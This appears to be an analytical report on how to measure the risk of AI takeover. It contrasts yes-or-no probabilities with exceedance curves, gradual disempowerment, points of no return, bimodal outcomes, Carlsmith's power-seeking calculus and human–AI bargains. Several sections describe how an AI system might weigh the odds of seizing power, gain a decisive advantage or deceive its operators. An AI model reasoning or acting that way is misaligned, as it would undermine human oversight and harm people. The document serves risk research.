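| A hospital's AI system ignores instructions for an hour, and one patient is injured | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An AI system locks engineers out of a power grid for months, and hundreds die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems gradually come to make nearly all decisions, but none disobeys and nobody is hurt | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |

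The gradual case would be the largest loss of human influence in the table, yet it meets neither of the state laws' conditions. The laws count deaths, injuries and property damage, which do not measure influence, and they require a single incident, while the gradual case takes thirty years. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 5 would still not cover it. The laws also specify how large a loss must be, but not how probable it must be for the risk to count as "material".

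### What a single cut loses

Suppose that influence can be measured by one number, which the variety of possible measures makes doubtful. Let *X* be the share of human influence that is permanently lost, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The exceedance curve is

*S*(*x*) = P(*X* ≥ *x*),

and a yes-or-no estimate is *S*(*c*), the height of the curve at one chosen cut *c*.

Under one set of beliefs about the future (case A), humans have a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of losing nothing. Under another (case B), they have a 10% chance of losing everything, a 50% chance of losing half of their influence, and a 40% chance of losing nothing.

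| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing at least 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of losing at least 0.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Expected loss | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. In case B it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.35. With the cut at 0.9, two people who held these beliefs would both report a 10% risk of takeover, although one expects more than three times as much loss as the other. With the cut at 0.5, the person who expects the greater loss would report 60%, and the other would still report 10%.

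The expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve between 0 and 1. In case B the curve has a height of 0.6 up to *x* = 0.5 and 0.1 from there to *x* = 1, so the area is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. A yes-or-no estimate gives only the curve's height at one point, and curves with very different areas can pass through that point.

A single cut can leave a wide range of possible expected losses. Suppose a listener learns only that there is a 10% chance of losing at least 0.9. The expected loss could be as low as 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, if the bad outcomes are all exactly 0.9 and the others involve no loss. It could be almost as high as 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.91, if the bad outcomes are total losses and the others fall just short of the cut. If she also learns that the chance of losing at least 0.5 is 60%, the range shrinks to between 0.34 and 0.75, half its former width. Estimates at two or three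 well-spaced cuts can therefore recover much of what a single cut loses, without anyone having to estimate the whole distribution.

The missing information can change which policy looks best. Suppose that in case B a government can carry out only one of two policies. The first reduces the middle loss from half of humans' influence to a quarter. The second cuts the chance of total loss from 10% to 5% and raises the chance of no loss by 5 percentage points.

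| | No policy | Halve the middle loss | Halve the chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing at least 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of losing at least 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Probability of losing at least 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| Expected loss | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

Halving the middle loss reduces the expected loss by 0.125, while halving the chance of total loss reduces it by only 0.05. But an official who watches only the probability of losing at least 0.9 will choose to halve the chance of total loss, because the other policy leaves that probability at 10%. With the cut at 0.5, she would choose to halve the middle loss, and with the cut at 0.2, she would go back to halving the chance of total loss. The exceedance curves for the two policies cross, so their ranking depends on where she sets the cut.

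If one policy's curve is at or below the other's at every level of loss, no cut can reverse the ranking, though some cuts may show a tie. The first policy is also at least as good for anyone who thinks losing more influence is never better than losing less. A single cut is fairly safe for comparing such policies, for example when a measure makes every degree of loss less likely.

Thresholds also exaggerate small changes near the cut. If a policy reduced the middle loss in case B from 0.50 to 0.49, the probability of losing at least 0.5 would fall from 60% to 10%, but the expected loss would fall by only 0.005. A policymaker judged on that probability could claim a great success for a policy that did almost nothing to reduce the expected loss.

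### When one cut is enough

The calculations so far assume that losing half of human influence is half as bad as losing all of it. But people who kept half of their influence might still be able to protect nearly everything they cared about, so losing half might do only 1% of the harm of losing all of it.

The expected harm in case B would then be 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.105, barely more than the 0.10 in case A. Halving the middle loss would reduce expected harm by at most 0.005, the middle outcome's entire contribution. Halving the chance of total loss would still reduce it by 0.05, ten times that maximum. Under these assumptions, the official who set her cut at 0.9 was right, and she needed little information beyond the probability of near-total loss.

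Which policy is better depends on how bad the middle outcome is. Suppose that the money spent on the middle outcome halves its probability, from 50% to 25%, instead of its size. If the middle outcome does a fraction *h* of the harm of total loss, this reduces expected harm by 0.25 × *h*, measured as a share of the harm of total loss. Halving the chance of total loss reduces it by 0.05, so the two policies are equal when *h* is 0.2. Given these probabilities, spending on the middle outcome is better if losing half of human influence is more than a fifth as bad as losing all of it. How bad a partial loss would be is partly an ethical question, so it can't be determined from an exceedance curve.

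In general, for any cut *c*,

expected harm = *S*(*c*) × (average harm above the cut) + (1 − *S*(*c*)) × (average harm below the cut).

A yes-or-no estimate gives only *S*(*c*). It is a good summary if outcomes below the cut contribute little to the total and outcomes above it are about equally bad. The first condition holds if partial losses are very unlikely, as when the possibilities cluster at the extremes, or do very little harm. Using the estimate to compare policies also assumes that neither policy changes the average harm on either side of the cut by much.

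Partial losses have to contribute little to expected harm compared with total loss, and whether they do depends on how likely total loss is. If the middle outcome still has a 50% chance and 0.01 of the harm of total loss, but the chance of total loss falls to 0.1%, then total loss contributes 0.001 to the expected harm and partial loss contributes 0.005, five times as much. Someone who thinks complete takeover is very unlikely therefore has more reason to ask about the rest of the distribution than someone who puts it at 10%, even if they agree about everything else.

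### Precedents in nuclear safety and insurance

Engineers and insurers had to describe risks with many possible sizes of loss long before anyone estimated the chance of an AI takeover. In Kaplan and Garrick's standard account, a risk is a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

To turn the triplets into an exceedance curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Case B has three triplets: total loss, with a probability of 10% and damage of 1; partial loss, with 50% and 0.5; and no loss, with 40% and 0. The running totals give the heights of the curve, which are 10% at damage of 1, 60% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.

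Kaplan and Garrick also objected to defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Under that definition, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance count as the same risk whenever their expected losses match. Their objection applies to the expected losses above as well as to yes-or-no estimates. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 0.1%, but few people would be indifferent between them. Kaplan and Garrick recommended drawing a family of curves instead of one when the probabilities were uncertain.

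Nuclear engineers were already using such curves. The Reactor Safety Study, completed in 1975 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plotted how often reactor accidents could be expected to kill more than a given number of people, from a few to thousands. Insurers draw similar curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, measuring losses in money instead of deaths. An insurer can read from the curve the loss to expect about once in ten years and the much larger loss to expect about once in two hundred.

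People in these industries use single cuts too. Nuclear regulators often judge a reactor by the estimated frequency of core damage, which is a yes-or-no event. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, which is one point on a curve of possible losses. In both cases analysts have studied the outcomes on either side of the line, so they know roughly what the single number omits. They also have records of equipment failures and insurance claims, but no comparable records exist for AI takeover. The precedent supports describing AI outcomes as a distribution, but it does not show that anyone could estimate the probabilities.

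Something close to Kaplan and Garrick's triplet has entered European AI policy. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express these estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and one permitted format pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. They may proceed with the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. For loss of control, they base that judgement on tiers defined mainly by the model's capabilities, such as its performance on tests, and may add estimates of risk. A developer could therefore estimate an entire exceedance curve and still use a capability threshold to decide whether to release the model.

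## How influence is lost over time

The curves in the previous section show how much influence humans might lose, but not how that loss would change over time. Suppose people lose half of their influence to AI in 2040 and win it back by 2070. In 2100 this future would count as no loss, the same as one in which they never lost any, although a generation lived through a serious loss. Two futures can also look the same at one moment while heading in opposite directions. If humans have lost 30% of their influence in 2060, the outlook is much worse if the loss was 10% in 2050 than if it was 50%.

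How quickly influence is lost also matters, because people need time to respond. A parliament that takes four years to pass a law may be able to halt a loss that unfolds over thirty years, but not one that unfolds in a week.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they need human work and thought to run, so neglecting people harms them. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, neglecting people will do these systems less harm.

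A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI does her work instead, she loses her wages, and firms have less reason to produce what she wants. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, so a lasting fall in what consumers could spend would change what the economy produces.

This can happen without any firm wanting it. A company that checks every decision its AI systems make will be slower than a rival that doesn't. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and provide safe conditions when they hire people, but they have almost no comparable obligations when they use software. Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation can make it happen sooner. A student who thinks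 AI will soon do accounting has less reason to study it, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives firms more reason to buy AI.

Wages may be a poor warning sign that humans are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. In the model, wages rise during the first phase of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who used pay to measure human influence would see no decline for years.

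Labour's share of American output has held steady through a century of mechanisation, which counts somewhat against the whole account. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but AI might be able to do the new tasks too. Their economic argument depends heavily on that prediction, which can't be tested against past automation.

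Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices, art and media. Ideas compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A creed that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. If AI systems can produce ideas, pass them on and select among them, an idea could spread even if it harmed every person who encountered it. Ideas might also change faster than people could learn to resist the bad ones, since societies have needed decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation.

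An early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to another through culture is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it isn't yet a case of an idea spreading without human help.

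Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also depend on people to staff their security services, and those people might refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies' profits and used machines to run its offices and police its streets could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

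### How losses spread from one domain to another

People who lose influence in one domain might hope to regain it through another. For example, workers who lose their bargaining power could vote for a government that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work reliably, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies win favourable laws, they earn more and can spend more on the next campaign.

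A small model with invented figures shows how much such spillovers could matter. Suppose that humans lose 2 percentage points of their influence each year in the economy, in culture and in the state. Each domain also loses an extra 5% of whatever humans have already lost in each of the other two. If the three domains start together and *L* is the percentage lost so far in each, next year's figure is

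*L* + 2 + 0.05 × 2*L* = 1.1*L* + 2.

Humans would lose all their influence in 50 years without the spillover and in 19 years with it. After five years, they would have lost 10% without it and about 12% with it, a difference too small for a rough measure of influence to detect. Early observations might therefore reveal little about which path a society is on.

### Small harms and a final shock

On the path Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may grow richer while they lose influence, and nothing has to break down. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another slow path, which does end in a breakdown. She contrasts "decisive" existential risk, where a single abrupt event such as a seizure of power causes the damage, with "accumulative" risk, where many lesser harms add up. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, the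 harms she describes include manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Even if none of these is catastrophic alone, together they wear down political and economic systems until a society can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived.

Resilience here means the size of the largest shock a society can survive without collapsing. Suppose that the worst shock in any year has a probability of 1/*r*² of exceeding *r*.

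| Resilience | Chance of collapse in one year | Chance of collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 83% |

The shocks are equally likely in every row. Halving resilience quadruples the yearly risk because smaller shocks, which are more common, become fatal. A society could move from the first row to the last with no effect on figures for deaths or economic damage. If a banking crisis then destroyed it, an observer who looked only at the crisis would call the event sudden and might not mention AI.

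This history would be gradual until the collapse, which would be a yes-or-no event. A forecaster could watch only for the collapse, since it is clear and has a date, but to estimate its probability she would need to know how far resilience had already fallen.

### Whether people would push back

The simplest objection to gradual scenarios is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Governments often act quickly once a danger is obvious, as they did with airport security after the attacks of September 2001. Jedlička develops this objection into a fuller critique. He accepts that gradual scenarios are more realistic than older ones because they consider politics and culture, but argues that they still treat technology as the driving force and society as something it acts on.

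In his reading, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the kind that holds a process back, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. He traces the omission to their choice of theory. Both describe society as a set of connected systems, an approach that sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and deliberate action. In related work, Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) make the omission explicit. They model AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans, and state that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

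Jedlička then lists social processes that could redirect the path. The first is that people may respond to what they expect AI to do long before it does it, just as a sound bank can fail because customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development. Riots over jobs that AI was about to take could do more damage than the loss of the jobs.

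People also organise, as when English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' campaign for limits on AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and a movement of people it has displaced.

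Early choices can constrain later ones for a long time. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width become standard in the United States. Jedlička expects decisions about training data, safety rules and the open release of models to have similarly lasting effects on later AI systems. He also expects countries to diverge. Compared with the United States, the European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Kulveit's team describe a disempowerment that would be "global and permanent", but if countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, some might lose much less influence than others.

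The last process is psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, carers and teachers, and defend them. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and react against it.

These arguments make any single detailed scenario less likely, but they don't show that the total loss of influence would be small. Several of the processes could speed up the loss. A powerful bloc of AI-loyalists would defend further dependence, early decisions could lock in a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and people who love their AI companions may not want to restrict them. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. If the government responded to a failed revolt with permanent surveillance, people might have less influence than before.

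His claim that Kulveit and colleagues describe only harmful feedback is also too strong. They describe several restraints that exist today, including strikes, elections, the threat of an uprising, and the tendency of ruinous ideologies to destroy their own followers. They argue that AI weakens these restraints.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests how efforts to correct a loss of human influence could fail at each stage. People might not notice the loss, because output and living standards could be rising. Those who noticed might find it hard to agree on a response if AI systems shaped most of what they read and governments used the same systems to influence opinion. Even a united public would have less power to act. A general strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work, and a security force made of machines wouldn't change sides. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues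 treat this last point too briefly, by assuming that such a force would keep a revolution in check.

The model of spillovers can represent both sides of the disagreement. Suppose that each year people win back 15% of the influence they have lost. In one version, this rate stays constant. In the other, it falls in proportion to their remaining influence, so once they have lost half their influence, they win back only 7.5% of the loss each year.

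| Response | Loss after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 32% | 100% | Total loss in year 19 |
| Constant rate of 15% | 9% | 16% | 26% | Settles at 40% |
| Starts at 15%, weakens with influence | 9% | 17% | 34% | Total loss in year 36 |

A constant response limits the loss to 40%, while the weakening response only delays total loss by 17 years. The two cases look almost the same for the first ten years. Jedlička and Kulveit's team could both accept that people resist, so which of them is closer to the truth depends more on whether people can still resist after losing a good deal of influence. The Luddite revolt doesn't settle that question, because nineteenth-century employers and governments still needed English workers after it failed.

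### When a takeover happens

If influence is lost over decades, it isn't obvious when a takeover occurs. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, proposed dating it to the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much. AI systems might not take political control until years later. He had career planning in mind, since someone who spends ten years preparing to work on AI safety needs to know when it will be too late to help.

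Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI system, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and competitors who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to release their own. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

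In the first example, AI systems hold no power over anyone yet, so a measure of present human influence would show no loss. By Kokotajlo's definition, however, the takeover has already happened. Humans' current control and their ability to change the outcome are separate quantities, and either can fall first. Kokotajlo later added that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have their own points of no return, which a career plan should also take into account.

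A commenter in the discussion of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people could do about the danger. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. A 1-kilogram ball falling from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum each second, so a net that can hold 19.6 units can catch it during the first two seconds, and one that can hold 29.4 can catch it during the first three. The point of no return therefore can't be worked out first and then used to decide how strong a net to buy.

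The commenter thinks influence over the future is too complicated to end at one moment, so a point of no return is at best an approximation to a continuous loss. A pessimist should think that most of the chances to prevent a disaster have already passed, some when OpenAI was founded and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Historians could date a violent seizure of power, but where they placed the point of no return would depend on their assumptions about what people might have done instead.

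Kokotajlo replied that his point of no return applies to a particular group, the "we" of his definition, and comes when that group has lost most of its remaining influence. He measures the loss from the group's current influence, not from what it could have done five years earlier. His original post had also allowed that influence might disappear gradually, and that the loss might have begun years before.

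His reply gives the point of no return a clear meaning, but not always a stable date. Suppose the group's influence halves every five years, and that losing "most" of it means losing 90%. Its influence will then fall to a tenth of its level at any starting date in about 16.6 years. A member who made the calculation in 2020 would put the point of no return in late 2036, and one who made it in 2030 would put it in late 2046. The date moves later because each calculation starts from a smaller amount of influence. If instead the group's influence stayed level until 2035 and then vanished within a month, everyone who made the calculation before 2035 would get the same answer. Kokotajlo's concept is most useful for sudden losses, which also suit the yes-or-no framing best.

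Gradual losses can have a real threshold as well. In the version of the model where people's response weakens, let *L* now be the fraction of influence lost and *c* the initial strength of the response. The loss changes each year by

0.02 + 0.10*L* − *cL*(1 − *L*).

With *c* at 0.15, the result is always positive, so the loss grows until it is total. With *c* at 0.30, the result is zero at two levels of loss, 12% and 54%. A society that starts with no loss will settle at 12%. But if a war or a financial crisis pushed the loss above 54%, people would be too weak to reverse it, and it would grow to 100%.

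That level behaves like a point of no return, but it moves with *c*. If people respond more strongly, with *c* at 0.40, the threshold rises to 68%, so this second society can reverse a 60% loss that would be irreversible for the first. The commenter was right that the threshold depends on the possible responses, but for a given response, a loss that crosses it is irreversible.

Political will is especially hard to treat as fixed. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* discussed a "soft" point of no return, when people could still switch powerful AI systems off but governments no longer have the will to do it, and pointed out that will can disappear and come back. A government that refuses to act this year may act after an accident or an election, so its refusal alone does not show that the chance is permanently lost.

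### A distribution over paths

To describe these possibilities, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each final degree of loss, how quickly a society moves from one degree to the next, and how likely it is to recover from each. The following table uses invented numbers and the degrees of loss from the start of the report. It gives the chance of each possible next step and treats both a return to no loss and a total loss as final.

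| Present loss | Recovers by one degree | Stays there for good | Worsens by one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Serious | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Near-total | 5% | 15% | 80% |

A society that begins with a slight loss of influence has a 13.6% chance of ending in total loss. The chance rises to 45% if it reaches a serious loss and to 82% if it reaches a near-total one. On these figures, recovery becomes steadily less likely as the loss grows, and no single step is the point of no return.

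The table also determines an ordinary distribution over final outcomes. Starting from a slight loss, the chances are 55.1% for full recovery, 22.0% for a permanent slight loss, 6.8% for a serious one, 2.5% for a near-total one and 13.6% for total loss. Many different tables would give the same five numbers, so the table can't be worked out from them.

The missing information would help show when an intervention would do the most good. Suppose an intervention moves 10 percentage points from worsening to recovery in one row. In the first row, this cuts the chance of total loss from 13.6% to 8.7%. In the last row, it cuts it only to 12.6%, because most societies never get that far and most of those that do are lost anyway.

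Speed needs its own estimate, because the same table could describe a world in which each step takes ten years or one in which it takes a month. If the society eventually recovers, someone who cares about the people living through the loss would consider the slower world much worse, since the loss lasts far longer. But slow steps leave time for elections, court cases and new technology, so the numbers in the recovery column should probably be higher in the slower world. A forecaster who estimated speed and recovery separately could easily miss that connection.

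If Jedlička is right about divergence between countries, she would need a table for each major region and an estimate of how a loss in one affects the others. A region that kept its influence might help its neighbours recover theirs, or it might fall behind them economically and come under pressure to copy them.

The table has two independent probabilities in each row and rests on the strong assumption that the next step depends only on the present degree of loss, not on the society's history. People who had already recovered from one serious loss might have passed better laws and learned which warnings to heed. They might also be poorer, more divided and more dependent on the AI systems that helped them rebuild.

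## Whether outcomes cluster at the extremes

In the invented table above, a society that has partly lost its influence has a 15% to 20% chance of staying at that level permanently. Defenders of the yes-or-no framing would dispute those figures first, because they see partial loss as a temporary stage before recovery or total loss. If they are right, the distribution is bimodal, with most of the probability in two separate clusters.

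*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven published stories of AI takeover. A reader objected that the boundary between takeover and peaceful cooperation was less sharp than this list suggested. Martin agreed that the boundary was not sharp but thought the possible outcomes were probably "pretty bimodal", with people either keeping control of the future or continuing to lose it.

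The seven stories are not evidence that outcomes cluster at the extremes, because Clarke and Martin chose them as stories of takeover. Part of the gap between the extremes comes from how Martin sorts outcomes. If people compete and cooperate with AI systems but can still get what they want, he doesn't count that as a takeover. A world in which AI systems held 40% of all influence could therefore fall on the "kept control" side. Whether such a world would last is a separate question.

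### Why a partial loss might not last

One reason it might not last is that an AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could resist it. Martin takes this strictly, as the power to dictate any terms without a long struggle. He thinks the United States of 1965, with hundreds of nuclear missiles, would have had that power over the world of the late 1940s. The real United States of 1949 did not have it over the Soviet Union, because it had few bombs and could not have got enough bombers through. By this standard, a party can have the most powerful weapon on Earth and still have to share power with others.

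Clarke and Martin are unsure how easily an AI project could get so far ahead. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a one-year lead might be equivalent to a hundred-year lead today. But if the whole economy sped up as much, rivals would also copy the project's discoveries a hundred times faster, and a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is now. They expect something in between, because sharing discoveries depends on human institutions that AI would speed up less.

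They are also unsure how large a lead would be enough. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would need a substantial part of the world's output or computing power to outcompete everyone else. But Adolf Hitler commanded a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920, and twenty years later he controlled a good part of them.

Power also tends to bring more power. In one of the seven stories, by Kokotajlo, many AI systems work across the economy until one buys more computing hardware than the others. It uses the hardware to improve itself, which widens its lead, and eventually it can defeat all opposition.

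Unequal growth can lead to an extreme outcome without any fighting. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. AI systems would own half of all wealth after 70 years and 99% after 140. Humans would be over 60 times richer by then, so their loss would be near-total only in relative terms.

Shared rule may also be unstable because promises are hard to enforce once the balance of power has shifted. An AI system that agrees today to leave humans half of the world's resources may be able to take the other half in ten years. If people foresee this, they have a reason to attack while they still can, and the AI system has a reason to strike first. People may also weaken themselves by competing with one another. Native leaders in the Americas often knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader who was losing a war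 might still offer the British a foothold in return for soldiers, and his enemy would then need the French. Rival governments could similarly come to depend on AI systems.

### Two toy models

Two simple equations show how much depends on whether a loss feeds on itself. They are illustrations only, and the numbers in them are invented. Let *h* be the human share of influence, from 0 to 1. In the first model,

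d*h*/d*t* = *r* · *h*(1 − *h*)(*h* − θ),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the share changes, *r* sets the speed and θ (theta) is a tipping point. If *h* is above θ, the right-hand side is positive and the share grows towards 1. If *h* is below θ, the right-hand side is negative and the share falls towards 0. The table uses *r* = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, with time in years.

| Human share at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
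|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 80% | 99% |
| 51% | 53% | 57% | 87% |
| 49% | 47% | 43% | 13% |
| 45% | 37% | 20% | 1% |

The share changes continuously, but small differences at the start can grow into opposite outcomes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the starting share is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 90%. This implies a two-thirds chance that humans end up with everything and a one-third chance that they end up with nothing. The chance that their share is still between 10% and 90% falls from 100% at the start to 30% after 20 years and 4% after 40. A single number, the probability that humans end up with everything, is therefore enough to describe the distant future but not year 20, which still needs a distribution.

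In the second model,

d*h*/d*t* = *k*(*h*\* − *h*),

where *h*\* is a resting level and *k* sets how quickly the share returns to it. If humans start with all the influence, *h*\* is 40% and *k* is 0.1, their share will be 62% after ten years, 48% after 20 and 41% after 40. A war that cut the share to 10% would have no permanent effect, because the share would climb back to 40%.

A forecaster who believed this model but didn't know the resting level *h*\* would spread her probability over partial outcomes. Suppose she thinks *h*\* is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The chance that humans permanently lose at least half of their influence is then 50%, and the chance that they lose at least four fifths is 12.5%. In the first model both chances are one third, so the probability of takeover is the same whichever of the two thresholds defines it.

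A process can also combine the two patterns. In the earlier model, where public resistance weakens as people lose influence, a moderately strong response led to either a permanent loss of 12% or a total loss. The outcomes form two clusters, but one of them is a partial loss.

### What evidence would favour each model

A few quiet years would be weak evidence about which of these two models is closer to the truth, as with the earlier models of public resistance. In the first model, a society that starts with a human share of 49% loses less than two percentage points in ten years, because the share changes very slowly near the tipping point. People living there might reasonably think they had reached a lasting settlement with AI systems.

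Watching what happens after a disturbance would be more informative. If humans lost ground in a crisis and later recovered most of it, that would favour the second model, at least for losses of that size, whereas losses that each made the next one larger would favour the first. Comparing countries could also help. Countries that begin with slightly different degrees of dependence on AI should drift apart under the first model, unless they all start well to one side of the tipping point, and should converge under the second if their resting levels are similar. The gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals also matters, because a gap that keeps closing makes a decisive advantage less likely.

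Past monopolies give the second model some support. Martin's critic pointed out that people once had the same fears about Standard Oil, the railroad trusts, AT&T and IBM, and that competition and innovation usually stopped such companies from taking over everything. Martin replied that AI systems that seek power for themselves are a specific reason to expect the trend to continue this time. He allowed that the outcome could stay good if people could correct misbehaving systems with small fixes as problems appeared, such as denying them the resources they wanted. The railroad trusts are a weak precedent for either side because they needed human workers and customers.

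### When taking over is not easy

The case for clustering at the extremes often assumes that a powerful AI system would try to take everything. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) examined when that would be rational. The system must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must care about results in the world over a long enough period. For example, someone who only wants coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. The system must also prefer its best plan for taking over to its best option that doesn't involve taking over, which Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative".

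This last comparison depends on how much the system values the benign alternative, how much it would value the world it had taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it. Carlsmith assumes that the system roughly maximises expected value, so his condition can be written as

*p* · *S* + (1 − *p*) · *F* > *B*.

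Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* is the value of success minus how much the system dislikes the means, *F* is the value of failure, and *B* is the value of the benign alternative. If *S* is greater than *F*, the system will try only when *p* is greater than (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). The table shows this threshold when success is worth 100.

| Value of the benign alternative | Value of failure | Chance of success needed |
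|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 20 | −100 | 60% |
| 60 | −100 | 80% |

If an AI system were almost certain to succeed at taking over, it would hold back only if it had a benign alternative nearly as good as ruling the world. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies heavily on the assumption that success is almost certain. Bostrom imagined an AI system whose only task was to make at least one paperclip, and which took over the world to check and recheck that it had done so. The example makes sense only if the system gives up almost nothing by taking over. A system that also wanted something else could easily prefer to pursue that and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

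When taking over is harder, the other quantities begin to matter. An AI system that could take over only by destroying most of the world might find what was left worthless. If it needed allies with other goals, it would have to share what it gained. Training might also make it averse to lying or harming people. A system with many routes to power could probably find one that its aversions didn't rule out, but a system that could take over only by deceiving its operators might have no such route.

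A more pessimistic commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that AI systems of this kind would value the benign alternative at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and people would fail to make credible promises to share. If failure is also worth zero to such a system, it will attempt a takeover at almost any odds. If failure is worse for it than the benign alternative, it will still wait for better odds.

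If Carlsmith's argument is right, AI systems are less likely to attempt takeover while they are strong but not overwhelmingly so, but it does not follow that power would stay divided. He hopes that people can use these weaker systems to improve safety research and computer security before much stronger ones arrive, which would make this middle period valuable even if it were short. He also says that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing, and he expects takeover scenarios to involve, at some point, AI systems aiming at takeover directly.

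### Bargains and balances

If an AI system is unsure of winning a war with humans, both sides can gain from a bargain. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the other 80 to the winner. The AI system has a 30% chance of winning. If both sides care only about the expected number of units, war is worth 24 units to the AI system and 56 to humans. Any peaceful division that gives the AI system between 24 and 44 units is better for both. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, the range becomes 72 to 92 units, and humans are left with at most 28.

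Bargains like these could produce a range of partial outcomes, because the human share would depend on how a war would probably go. The two sides would also have to renegotiate whenever the odds changed. In terms of the second toy model, the resting level would keep falling as long as AI systems grew stronger relative to people. A middle outcome is therefore stable only if the balance of power stops shifting or something binds the stronger side to an old agreement.

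One proposal for an early bargain is an amnesty, in which a government or an AI company would promise a reward to any AI system that admitted to goals its makers did not intend. A system that wanted paperclips might get a million of them, and one that wanted to be left alone might get its own data centre. Researchers could then question the system to learn what went wrong in its training. A system that could take the whole world would refuse, but a weaker one might accept. Kokotajlo mainly worried that people would break the promise, since AI systems have no legal rights and a frightened public might not tolerate an AI system having its own data centre.

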